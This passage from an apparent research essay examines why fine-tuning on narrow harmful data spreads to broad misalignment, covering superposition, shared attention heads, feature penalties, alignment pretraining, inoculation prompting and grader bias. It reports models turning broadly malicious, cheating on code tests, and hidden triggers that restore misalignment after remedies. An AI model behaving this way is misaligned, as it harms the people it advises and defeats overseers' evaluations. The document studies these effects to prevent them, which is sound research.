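A network may also be able to separate two traits, but only by incurring a larger penalty in training. Prieto and colleagues trained other networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of text. With 200 hidden numbers, the network stored related words, such as sports terms, close together. With 800, the clusters weakened, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Giving each of the 10,000 words its own direction of length 1 makes the squares add up to about 10,000. Using the correlations between words to reconstruct them all from 800 shared dimensions brings the total down to 800, so weight decay favours this solution even though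 the network has other ways to store the words.

Finally, gradient descent may not reach the separate solution even when that solution has no higher loss. In the two-parameter network with the loss (A − 1)², B ended at 0.6, although setting the second parameter to −0.75 would have kept B at 0 with the same loss. Adding weight decay turns this path effect into a penalty on the separate solution, because the squares of the two parameters add up to 1 in the solution that gradient descent finds and to 1.56 in the one that keeps B at 0.

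All three constraints would produce a correlated shift after fine-tuning, so the shift alone shows only that training from this starting model, with these data and this optimizer, led to both traits. To show that there is a penalty for separating the traits, a researcher needs a second model in which they are separate and the loss or the parameters are larger. A hard limit is the easiest constraint to refute, since one model with trait A but not trait B is enough. Such models exist for insecure code, because some of the model copies that Schreiber and Goldstein saved had learned most of the coding task before any misalignment was detectable. The constraint to look for in emergent misalignment is therefore a penalty or a path effect.

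### How strengthening one feature strengthens another

A space with 5,120 dimensions can hold at most 5,120 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably represents many more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied how small networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition.

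For example, a network can represent three features as arrows of length 1 in a plane, set 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, the measured strengths are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero gives the right answer. When the first two are active together, those two each measure 0.5 instead of 1. So the arrangement works well only if the features are rarely active at the same time.

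Overlap matters for training as well as for storage. A 2026 paper by Minegishi and others uses it to explain emergent misalignment, arguing from the gradient that training which strengthens one feature also strengthens others in proportion to their similarity. A single layer is enough to see why. Suppose the layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of parameters W to produce its activations, and the strength of feature A is the inner product of those activations with a direction u_A of length 1. If the loss on a training example falls at a rate g as A gets stronger, a step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

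ΔW = ηg u_A xᵀ

On a new prompt with input x′, the strength of feature B then changes by

ηg (u_A · u_B)(x · x′)

The first bracket is the similarity between the two features, and the second is the similarity between the two inputs. Suppose the feature similarity is 0.3, the input similarity is 0.5, and the step raises A by 1 on the training prompt. Then B rises by 0.3 on the training prompt and by 0.15 on the new one. The expression is one layer's contribution to the trait kernel, with features in place of traits.

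The second bracket helps to explain why some test questions bring out more misalignment than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' activations on prompts before and after narrow fine-tuning. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, the more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning tended to change both.

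The main evidence for the first bracket comes from Minegishi and others, who tested their account on five models. Misalignment fell by 34.5 per cent when they removed the training samples closest to toxic features. Their account predicts such a reduction, but there is a simpler explanation. Those samples may just be the most harmful ones, in which case removing them would reduce the training pressure towards misalignment regardless of how much the features overlap. About two thirds of the misalignment also remained after filtering.

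Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the weight gradient. According to the one-layer formula, this should set the first bracket to zero for every feature in that subspace, but misalignment formed at almost the same rate as before. Real networks have dozens of layers, and a change in an early layer can strengthen a feature in a later one by a route the formula leaves out. The formula therefore explains how overlap can cause spillover, but not how much of the spillover in a real model comes from direct overlap.

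### Whether closeness is an accident

Two features might be close in representation space because the network has too few dimensions to keep all its features apart, or because they are related in meaning. Spillover between them is purely a side effect only in the first case. If the features are related, their closeness probably helped the model predict text in pretraining, and the spillover stems from that earlier benefit.

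One way to tell the difference is to train the same network again from a different random start. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) did this with small models that had to represent between 6 and 90 classes in a third as many dimensions. For each kind of data the researchers trained ten models, recorded how similar every pair of classes was within each model, and correlated these patterns between models:

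| Correlations in the input data | Agreement between models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| Between pairs of classes | 0.25 to 0.47 |
| Across all the classes | 0.80 to 0.92 |

If nothing in the data favours placing two classes close together, how close the network places them depends largely on its random starting weights. Nearly the same arrangement appears in every training run when the data are correlated throughout.

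Prieto and colleagues explain why a network would place correlated features together. If "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same passages and their features overlap, the presence of one helps to reconstruct the other. The usual picture of superposition instead treats overlap as noise that the network has to filter out. Features that rarely occur together can share dimensions too. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that when a network has to overlap some features, it tends to put anti-correlated ones in the same small group. In some of the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained, features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Strengthening one member of such a pair would weaken the other.

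Gong, Lai and colleagues report in *Signal in the Noise* that counterintuitive overlaps between features in large language models transfer across architectures and training methods. They attribute this to stable associations of meaning that people can't yet fully interpret. An overlap that looks arbitrary may therefore still reflect the models' training text. Hunter and colleagues found similar spillover in different models, which is consistent with this explanation, though shared fine-tuning examples could also explain the similarity.

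### What individual neurons contribute

Superposition became popular partly because researchers kept finding neurons that seemed to do several unrelated things. A neuron here is a hidden unit that computes one number and adds a fixed direction, scaled by that number, to the model's activations. If the same neuron responds to cat faces and car fronts, as one in an image model appeared to, training on cats could easily disrupt the model's recognition of cars.

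Several studies from 2026 suggest that researchers overestimated this kind of sharing. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to the way a neuron grows during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also trained image models of different sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than unrelated ones. The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on the threshold below which activations are ignored.

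Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give more systematic evidence from another Qwen model. Most of its neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest, though some had several. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do.

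In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. This figure does not include neurons that contribute to unrelated concepts on separate occasions. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and when it is John the evangelist. Training a model not to name the tool could change this neuron and make the model worse at naming the evangelist, even though the neuron adds the same name in both cases.

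A trait also depends on far more than one neuron. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word-piece to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. Answers that display different traits will probably use many of the same neurons, even if each neuron has one clear meaning. The answers would then share sub-tasks, such as setting a tone or recognizing a request for advice.

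Clean neurons do not eliminate accidental links either. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) notes that even perfectly separated features would still have to communicate through a shared space with few dimensions. This can create connections between unrelated features, and the paper calls those that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour "interference weights". Spillover through such a connection would be purely a side effect.

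None of these studies measured spillover between traits, so they are only indirect evidence about it, but they do make it less likely that insecure code and admiration for dictators are linked by chance. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, with those of the original models. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining.

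### Shared heads in misaligned models

If fine-tuning reuses mechanisms a model already has, different harmful datasets should use the same parts of the model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested this in attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They then copied the output of one head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the original's activations in a direction associated with misalignment.

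Three heads were among the top five in all three models. With 368 heads to choose from, three random sets of five would have, on average, only about 0.001 heads in common. The researchers next replaced the top five heads' contributions in each fine-tuned model with those of the original model, and a grading model counted the misaligned answers:

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
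|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads also had partly the same function in each model. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another, this recovered between 59 and 119 per cent of the heads' original effect on which of two fixed answers the model favoured.

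These results suggest that misalignment develops from mechanisms already in the original model, as a path effect would require. The constraint is fairly loose, though, because some misalignment survived the replacement, including more than half of it in the medical model. The evidence is also limited to nine test prompts and one original model, and all three training runs used the same random seed. Broad misalignment would count as a side effect of shared parameters only if the narrow bad advice also depended on these heads, and the results for broad misalignment can't establish that.

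### Looking for a narrower solution

A path effect should depend on how training proceeds. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, while others repeatedly raised it, which can move a model from one solution to another. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. A large gap in alignment would have suggested that the better run had found a narrower solution.

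Much of the apparent difference was probably noise, because the gaps were small and shrank as the researchers used more test answers. In most of their experiments, across models and datasets, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the runs all reached the same solution or reached different solutions that all cause broad misalignment.

The result suggests that the path is not just a quirk of one schedule, but it is weak evidence that no narrower solution exists. All the runs started from the same model and used the same data, and changing the schedule adds no pressure against misalignment. Zhang and colleagues also cite Soligo and others, who found a narrow solution but reported that a general one was much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. If the narrow solution's lower efficiency means that it needs larger parameter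 changes for the same loss, the constraint comes partly from the size of the change required.

### Blocking the main route

Direct pressure works much better. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice until it became broadly misaligned. They then searched layer 20 of 32 for features that had changed, and kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. Finally, they trained the original model again with an added penalty. The penalty is zero unless one of the 20 features moves past its original level in the harmful direction, and then it grows with the square of the excess.

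Without the penalty, 40 per cent of answers to general test questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21 per cent, while the model still gave bad financial advice about as often as before. A very strong penalty reduced it to 2.8 per cent but made 12 per cent of answers incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 features also worked for other kinds of harmful training data, such as bad legal advice and insecure code. At one setting, misalignment fell by an average of 93 per cent across six datasets, and performance on the narrow task fell by an average of only 4 per cent. Penalizing random features did not have this effect.

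The same architecture can give bad financial advice and behave well elsewhere, so no hard limit in these models forces the narrow and broad misconduct to occur together. Removing most of the broad misconduct also raised the fine-tuning loss only modestly, so separating it from the narrow behaviour makes the model's fit to the fine-tuning data at most slightly worse.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment can't show that the misalignment came from shared parameters rather than from the data. They kept the examples the same but added a penalty to the objective, which in Lande's terms is selection against B. A strong enough penalty would keep B low regardless of what had been raising it.

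Training for more epochs, meaning further passes through the same data, gradually brought misalignment back even under strong penalties. The 20 blocked features might have changed their meaning, the later layers might have learned to work around the block, or the model might have found other features in or before layer 20. A check of the autoencoder gave no sign that the features had changed. Freezing the later layers didn't stop misalignment from returning, but replacing the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model eliminated it. A new search at that layer found more features that could cause misalignment, and blocking these along with the original 20 kept it lower. The evidence therefore favours the third explanation, that the model found other features in or before layer 20.

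Misalignment may return after the main features are blocked because the block is incomplete. If blocking cuts the overlap between traits A and B from 0.6 to 0.06, B rises a tenth as fast, but it still reaches its old level after ten times as much push on A. This can happen even if misalignment does not reduce the loss. Alternatively, a broadly malicious persona may make the bad advice easier to produce, and training would then favour any route that restores the persona. In that case, the runs in which misalignment returned should fit the training data better than runs of the same length in which a wider block suppressed it.

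## Correlations that come from the training data or the measurement

Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the training examples the same and changed the objective. To find out whether a correlation is a data artifact, a researcher instead has to keep the architecture and the objective the same and rebalance the examples so that the two traits occur independently. If the correlation disappears, the old examples caused it.

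Suppose that of 100 examples, 40 show both A and B, 40 show neither, 10 show only A, and 10 show only B. The correlation between the traits is 0.6. With 25 examples of each kind, each trait would still appear in 50 examples, but the correlation would be zero. This balance is impossible in many fine-tuning sets because every example shows A. In that case, B should be as common in the examples as it is in the model's own answers, so that training doesn't make B more or less common.

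Rebalancing the training data is similar to the shuffling test for an optimized package. A combination that a model learned because human authors' habits go together would count as both a data artifact and an optimized package. The clearest data artifacts are combinations in which having the traits together added no gain. For example, when the demonstrations were all both formal and cautious, training reinforced each trait separately.

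These correlations can enter during pretraining, because traits occur together in human text, or during fine-tuning, because examples chosen for one trait also carry another that nobody intended. A correlation can also exist only in the scores, because the test for one trait partly measures another. Rebalancing the examples won't remove this kind of correlation, so researchers need a different test.

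### A language with no authors

Since nobody can rebalance all of human writing, one alternative is to invent a language and control everything written in it. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* with GPT-2-small, a small and rather old network design, which they trained from scratch.

The units of the language represent ideas. Each idea has its own small grammar, which can express it as several strings of symbols. A topic is a set of 16 ideas, with probabilities for which idea follows which, and a prompt is a sequence of three to six ideas from one topic. A task is a rule for picking the answer out of the prompt, and every rule has two versions. In one task, the answer is the last idea in the prompt under version 1 and the first under version 2.

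Askin and colleagues pretrained the network on both versions, then fine-tuned it to use version 1 for every topic and task, and called the result aligned. They then trained it for ten steps on version 2, in only one topic and one task. "Misalignment" here means only a rise in version 2 answers, since neither version is better than the other. In the run below, the network learned to name the first repeated idea instead of the first idea that occurs only once.

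| Task | Rise in version 2 answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained task | 84 to 93 |
| Most frequent or least frequent idea | 59 to 78 |
| Last or first idea | 28 to 39 |
| Two tasks about other positions in the prompt | 11 to 21 |
| Majority or minority idea | about 0 |

The ranges cover five topics. One of them shared almost nothing with the training topic, yet the trained task shifted about as much on it as on the others. Misalignment was correlated much more with the task than with the topic.

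This language has no authors. Each pretraining example used one version or the other with a fixed probability, so no writer preferred version 2 in every task, and the network could gain nothing by guessing who was writing. The pretraining data were in effect already balanced, yet version 2 still spread between tasks. Askin and colleagues attribute the spread to the tasks sharing ways of selecting an idea, which would make it a side effect of shared parameters. This explanation is incomplete, because the majority task also requires counting but did not shift. The spread may also come from the alignment stage, which paired the tasks by teaching version 1 in all of them at once.

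Askin and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary language. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticizing a text and summarizing one). For each of the twelve combinations, they fine-tuned a separate copy of several open models on harmful answers. Misalignment was usually highest on prompts with the same task as the training data. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the average rate across all twelve combinations was between 46 and 48 per cent whatever the training topic, but it ranged from 24 per cent after training on summaries to 63 per cent after training on tutoring.

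This fits poorly with the simplest form of persona selection, in which any kind of bad answer reveals the same malicious character. But the summaries may also have been weaker evidence of malice, because a bad summary mostly leaves out warnings, and Askin and colleagues loosened their threshold for harm when they collected this part of the data.

They also used the artificial language to vary the pretraining mix, training four networks in which version 2 made up 32.5, 55, 77.5 or 100 per cent of the pretraining examples. They aligned all four in the same way, then misaligned each on a single combination of topic and task. To measure the spread, they divided the rate of version 2 answers in other combinations by the rate in the trained one. For the hard task of naming every idea in the prompt that belongs to a hidden set, this ratio rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as version 2 became more common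 in pretraining. For the easy task of naming the last or first idea, it stayed between about 0.27 and 0.31.

So the pretraining data can affect how far a later change spreads, at least for tasks that are hard for the network. Askin and colleagues suggest that a network must be trained on version 2 of a hard task often before it can build a representation of it that works across topics. The rates may include some version 2 answers that alignment had never removed, which would inflate the ratio. The easy task started from the same four aligned networks and hardly changed, so this is probably not the whole explanation. A more basic limit is that the rebalancing test requires changing whether version 2 in one task goes with version 2 in another, and the experiment changed only how common version 2 was.

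### What models read about AI

Real pretraining text contains many stories and essays in which an AI deceives people or seizes power. A model told that it is an AI assistant might therefore predict that it will behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying only the text related to AI.

One model read ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out nearly all discussion of AI, along with other non-human minds behaving badly, which removed about 9 per cent of the documents. The other two read ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose either badly or well. The test questions each described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned option. Before any assistant training, the models chose the misaligned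 option at these rates:

| Pretraining text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents described the same kinds of situation as the article questions, with thousands of documents for each question, so the first column of results may partly reflect training on similar situations. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the textbook questions. The good documents helped there too, while the bad ones had no effect. The benefit also remained after assistant training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on the good documents chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for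 the model trained on ordinary text.

Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Every model became emergently misaligned whichever dataset it was trained on, and none of the pretraining mixes gave consistent protection. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports similar rates of emergent misalignment, between 6.6 and 7.3 per cent, in two models with this kind of pretraining and one without it.

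The pretraining text changed how the models initially behaved but didn't remove the link between narrow and broad misconduct. This is evidence against the idea that emergent misalignment happens because people write so much about evil machines, since the filtered model's pretraining data contained very little such writing. Models could still have learned the link from human characters, because the filter left in text about villainous people, and none of the four mixes separated traits that occur together in human authors.

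In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, web pages selected for how strongly they activated persona features caused misalignment reliably only after a model had turned them into new questions and answers. To measure how much the pages' content contributed, Vetter and colleagues also trained models on question-and-answer pairs based on random pages. In Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, 10.4 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on pairs based on the selected pages, compared with 4.0 per cent for random pages. Across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with the selected pages. Pages chosen for a feature in one model also caused misalignment when used to train another, so the effect does not depend on the peculiarities of one model.

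Vetter and colleagues know of no human-written fine-tuning set that has caused emergent misalignment, and they suggest testing human-written instructions and answers next. That would help show whether the model-written pairs caused misalignment because they sounded like an assistant or because a model wrote them.

### Learning one of two paired traits

Researchers can deliberately pair two traits in fine-tuning data, which are far easier to control than pretraining data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to short mathematics questions so that every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 learned both traits from these examples and also showed them when answering unrelated questions.

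To teach the model only the capitals, Tan and colleagues put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example, rather than taking the more obvious approach of translating the answers into English. When they removed the instruction at test time, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish with almost no capitals. They call this method inoculation prompting.

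The method also worked when no training example showed both traits. A model trained on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and French about 40 per cent. When Tan and colleagues added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait unsurprising, which leaves less for training to change. Suppose a model chooses between Spanish and English, and picks Spanish with probability p. A training step on a Spanish answer raises its raw score for Spanish in proportion to the steepness of the imitation loss, which is 1 − p. If the instruction raises p from 0.01 to 0.95, this push falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The push towards capitals stays about the same, because the instruction doesn't mention them.

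The explanation predicts that an instruction will work only if it leads the model to expect the trait. Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. Telling the model that it was Bob suppressed the learning of Spanish about as well as the direct instruction did. Telling it that it was Alice was less effective at suppressing capitals, for no obvious reason. A separate experiment with insecure code used a placebo instruction that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention errors in the code. The placebo failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

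In the two-trait equation, an effective instruction removes most of the push on one trait. If Spanish had risen because it shared parameters with capitals, training on capitals should have raised it even with the instruction, but it stayed close to zero. The correlation between the two habits therefore came almost entirely from the training data, as we would expect given that the researchers invented the pairing.

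Emergent misalignment is a harder case because its training examples need not look malicious to a reader. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on eccentric tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. Popular tastes did not have this effect. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment, both in this model and in models trained on insecure code or on cheating at tasks, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Tan and colleagues infer that the model had somehow perceived ill intent in the examples, and that the instruction accounted for it. On this view, the harmless framing in Betley's experiment, where users wanted flawed code for a security course, was also a kind of inoculation.

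A concurrent project in an Anthropic fellowship programme applied the same technique to code that passes its tests by cheating. Models were less likely to cheat without being asked if their training prompts had included a request to cheat.

### Traits that return in the right context

Developers train an inoculated model on prompts that contain an instruction and test it on prompts that don't. The model may still have learned the unwanted trait, but only for prompts that resemble the training prompts. Riché and Warncke call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, and report that training with even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can keep a trait from appearing when that prompt is absent. The trait that developers wanted can also weaken.

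The one-layer formula given earlier suggests why. In that formula, the change on a new prompt is proportional to its similarity to the training prompts. Putting the same sentence in front of every training example lowers this similarity for any test prompt without the sentence, so both traits spread less. Varying the wording should help, because the model can no longer rely on one fixed sentence. Riché and Warncke found that rephrasing the instruction restored the wanted trait but also brought back some of the unwanted one.

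This weakens the evidence from inoculation but doesn't overturn it. In the Spanish experiment, the model learned capitals in the same altered context as Spanish and still often used them without the instruction, so a mismatch between training and test prompts can't explain why only the capitals carried over. The mismatch might explain why the Spanish instruction made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well than usual, although Tan and colleagues didn't find this side effect in Qwen2.5-7B.

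The problem is more serious for emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies: mixing harmless examples into the harmful data, training on good behaviour afterwards, and inoculation. After each one, models could pass the standard tests and still become broadly misaligned when a prompt resembled the training data. With inoculation, a sentence similar in form to the training instruction could also trigger misalignment, even if it meant the opposite.

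The result for mixed data shows how rebalancing can fail. Suppose all the harmful examples are about code and the harmless ones are about everything else. Adding more of these harmless examples makes harmful answers rarer overall, but every request for code in the training data still has a harmful answer. To break that association, the developer would need to add harmless answers about code.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for such triggers. After inoculation, an unwanted trait could return when the prompt contained an instruction *not* to be malicious, a description of the model as a "surprising, mysterious assistant", or just a statement that good and evil are complicated. For a model trained on dangerous sports advice, a prompt about working in an adventure sports shop could be enough.

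They propose replacing the instruction with an adapter, a removable set of changes to the model's parameters. They train one adapter on separate examples of the unwanted trait, attach it and keep it fixed while training a second adapter on the mixed examples, then discard the first. The training prompts need no special instruction, so the trait has less to become attached to. In three set-ups where inoculation prompting had created triggers, the researchers found none with the basic version of the method. However, this version tended to preserve less of the wanted trait, and the averages over all nine set-ups are too uncertain to show how large its advantage is.

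One of those set-ups separates two traits more strikingly than the Spanish experiment does. The training answers were all in French, encoded with a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount that depends on its position in the word. The model couldn't write this cipher on request, so instructing it to do so was useless. When trained with an adapter that already produced the cipher, the model learned to answer in plain French without reliably learning the cipher, even though this training contained no unencoded French. It presumably knew French from pretraining and only had to learn when to use it.

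Some evidence also suggests that inoculation does more than hide a trait. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that a strong instruction cut emergent misalignment to between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent in all three of its models. Part of the protection remained even when the test included the instruction, a condition in which a trait that was only hidden should reappear.

Suppressing a trait does not, however, produce its opposite. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models that tend to agree with users' false claims about arithmetic. Inoculation rarely led these models to reject the claim and give the right answer. A model can apparently agree less with false claims without correcting them more, even though the two changes sound like one trait.

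### Correlations created by the test

Sometimes the correlation between two traits comes from the way researchers score them, and neither the network nor the examples link them. In Meyer and colleagues' questionnaire results, for example, models that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite. Any preference that affects both scores can produce a correlation in this way.

Suppose traits A and B are unrelated across a set of fine-tuned copies, and each has a variance of 1. A single grader scores both traits and gives polite copies the same extra marks on each. If this bonus is unrelated to the traits and has a variance of 0.5, the two scores have a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1.5 each, so they correlate at 0.33. Asking more questions won't remove this correlation, because averaging removes random grading mistakes but not the grader's preference for politeness.

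This problem can affect studies of correlated traits because they usually use a language model as the grader. Hunter and colleagues used one to score all 24 of their traits. Some of the association between narcissism and power-seeking, for instance, could come from the grader giving higher scores on both traits to responses with an arrogant tone.

Askin and colleagues checked their grader more carefully than most researchers do. A person labelled 400 answers and agreed with the grader on 88 to 96 per cent of them, depending on the task. A second language model's alignment scores correlated with the grader's at 0.87. These checks show that the grader usually recognizes a harmful answer. They can't rule out a bias in the grader, because the second model might share it. A better check for correlated traits A and B would be to have a different grader score each one and see whether the correlation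 shrinks.

The rules for counting answers also matter. Askin and colleagues used much the same threshold for misalignment as Betley's team, and left refusals out of the total. If a model gives 20 misaligned answers, 60 aligned answers and 20 refusals, its misalignment rate is 20 out of 80, or 25 per cent. If training turns every refusal into an aligned answer, the rate falls to 20 per cent, although the model gives just as many misaligned answers as before. Across many models, this counting rule alone would produce a correlation between refusal and misalignment.

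Prompts also differ in how much room they leave for bad behaviour. A question about whether to leave one's husband allows a coherent but terrible answer, whereas a request to check some rules for cooking steak hardly does. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate 240 prompts for this before seeing any answers, and higher-rated prompts generally drew more misaligned answers. They balanced the ratings across their four tasks, because otherwise a difference between two behaviours could simply result from using different questions.

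In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology, and found that the answers did not reliably predict the behaviour. Giving a model a persona changed its answers in the intended direction but had little consistent effect on its behaviour. A correlation between two questionnaire scores is therefore poor evidence that the corresponding behaviours are correlated.

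Even two multiple-choice tests can give different results about whether a model has changed. Tice and colleagues also gave their models a test of the Big Five, the standard personality dimensions such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. They found that these scores stayed stable across the versions they compared, and they report no damage from the documents about well-behaved AI. The same documents had made the models much less likely to choose misaligned options on the other test, so the Big Five scores alone would not have shown the main effect of the pretraining.

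### Whether "artifact" is the right word

One could object that a model which learns a real regularity in its data has learned correctly, so it is unfair to call the result an artifact. If careless authors really are rude more often than careful ones, a model that predicts more rudeness from careless authors is accurate.

That is true. The word describes what the correlation depends on and is not a criticism of the model. Linkage disequilibrium is also a real fact about a population, but breeders treat it differently from pleiotropy because it can disappear without any change in what the genes do. Similarly, a developer who finds that a correlation comes from the training examples can remove it by changing them, and has no reason to look for a flaw in the network.

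The objection is also stronger for some data than for others. In Tan and colleagues' examples, Spanish and capital letters went together because the researchers paired them, and a model that expects the pairing elsewhere will usually be wrong. Where a grader's taste produced the correlation, the model hasn't learned any regularity.

A model trained on human text may be right about people and still behave in a way its developer didn't want. Someone who gives dangerous medical advice may well be untrustworthy about money too, but the developer was training an assistant and may have collected the bad medical answers by mistake. Here the objection does defend the model's learning, and calling the correlation an "artifact" adds only that different text would have taught the model a different combination.

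## Whether the three explanations exclude one another

Suppose a model has learned from human text that people who give dangerous medical advice also tend to give bad financial advice. A developer fine-tunes it on bad medical advice, and its financial advice gets worse too. The two behaviours occur together in the pretraining text, which suggests a data artifact. Representing them jointly helped the model predict that text, which suggests an optimized package. The financial advice changed because it depends on parameters that fine-tuning changed to produce the bad medical advice, which makes the change a shared-parameter side effect.

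More than one of the three explanations can be correct for the same behaviour. The bad advice fits all three definitions, and such cases may be common in models pretrained on human writing. It is still sometimes reasonable to look for a single explanation. When GPT-4.1 learned to answer in Spanish and in capital letters, the researchers' own examples accounted for nearly all of the correlation.

### Answers to different questions

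In 1963 the biologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about an animal's behaviour. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists them as questions about the behaviour's function, the stages through which it evolved, the mechanism that causes it, and its development during the animal's life. Striped garter snakes that flee in a straight line have higher fitness, which bears on the behaviour's function, while the genes behind the behaviour bear on its mechanism. Finding those genes doesn't refute the claim that predators favoured the combination of stripes and straight flight.

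Tinbergen's questions directly inspired "Machine behaviour", a 2019 article in *Nature* by Iyad Rahwan and 22 colleagues, according to Quanta Magazine (2019). *Concept 1*, a summary from Rahwan's research centre at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, adapts the questions to machines. A machine has mechanisms that produce its behaviour, and it develops by taking in information from its environment. Its behaviour has consequences that make some machines more common than others. Past environments and human decisions continue to influence it, which corresponds to evolutionary history.

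Our three explanations seem at first to answer different questions. Shared parameters are a mechanism, the training examples are part of the model's development, and a gain in training is a kind of function. If so, the explanations could never conflict.

The match is imperfect, though. In Rahwan's scheme, function concerns why some machines spread, for example because customers like them. A flattering model could become popular even if flattery never lowered its training loss. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* also places both the training data and the architecture under the heading of development, so an explanation that cites a skewed dataset and one that cites a network's limited capacity would answer the same question.

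Two explanations can also conflict over how much of the same change each accounts for. In the two-parameter network, B rose by 0.9, of which 0.6 came through shared parameters and 0.3 from the data's direct effect on B. Attributing the whole rise to the direct effect would be wrong. Finding a mechanism is no evidence against a function, but how much each source contributed to a training run is a matter of fact, so explanations that give different amounts can't both be right.

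### From text to side effect

In the bad-advice case, the explanations describe successive steps of one process. A regularity in the text makes a joint representation useful, pretraining stores that representation in shared parameters, and fine-tuning on one behaviour then changes the other.

Two different experiments would remove the correlation between bad medical advice and bad financial advice. One would rebalance the text before pretraining, so that authors who give bad medical advice are no more likely than others to give bad financial advice. Training would then no longer favour representing the two together. The other would leave the text alone and, after pretraining, separate the parameters that the two behaviours share. A researcher who ran only the first experiment would be right to call the correlation a data artifact, and one who ran only the second would be right to call it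 a side effect of shared parameters.

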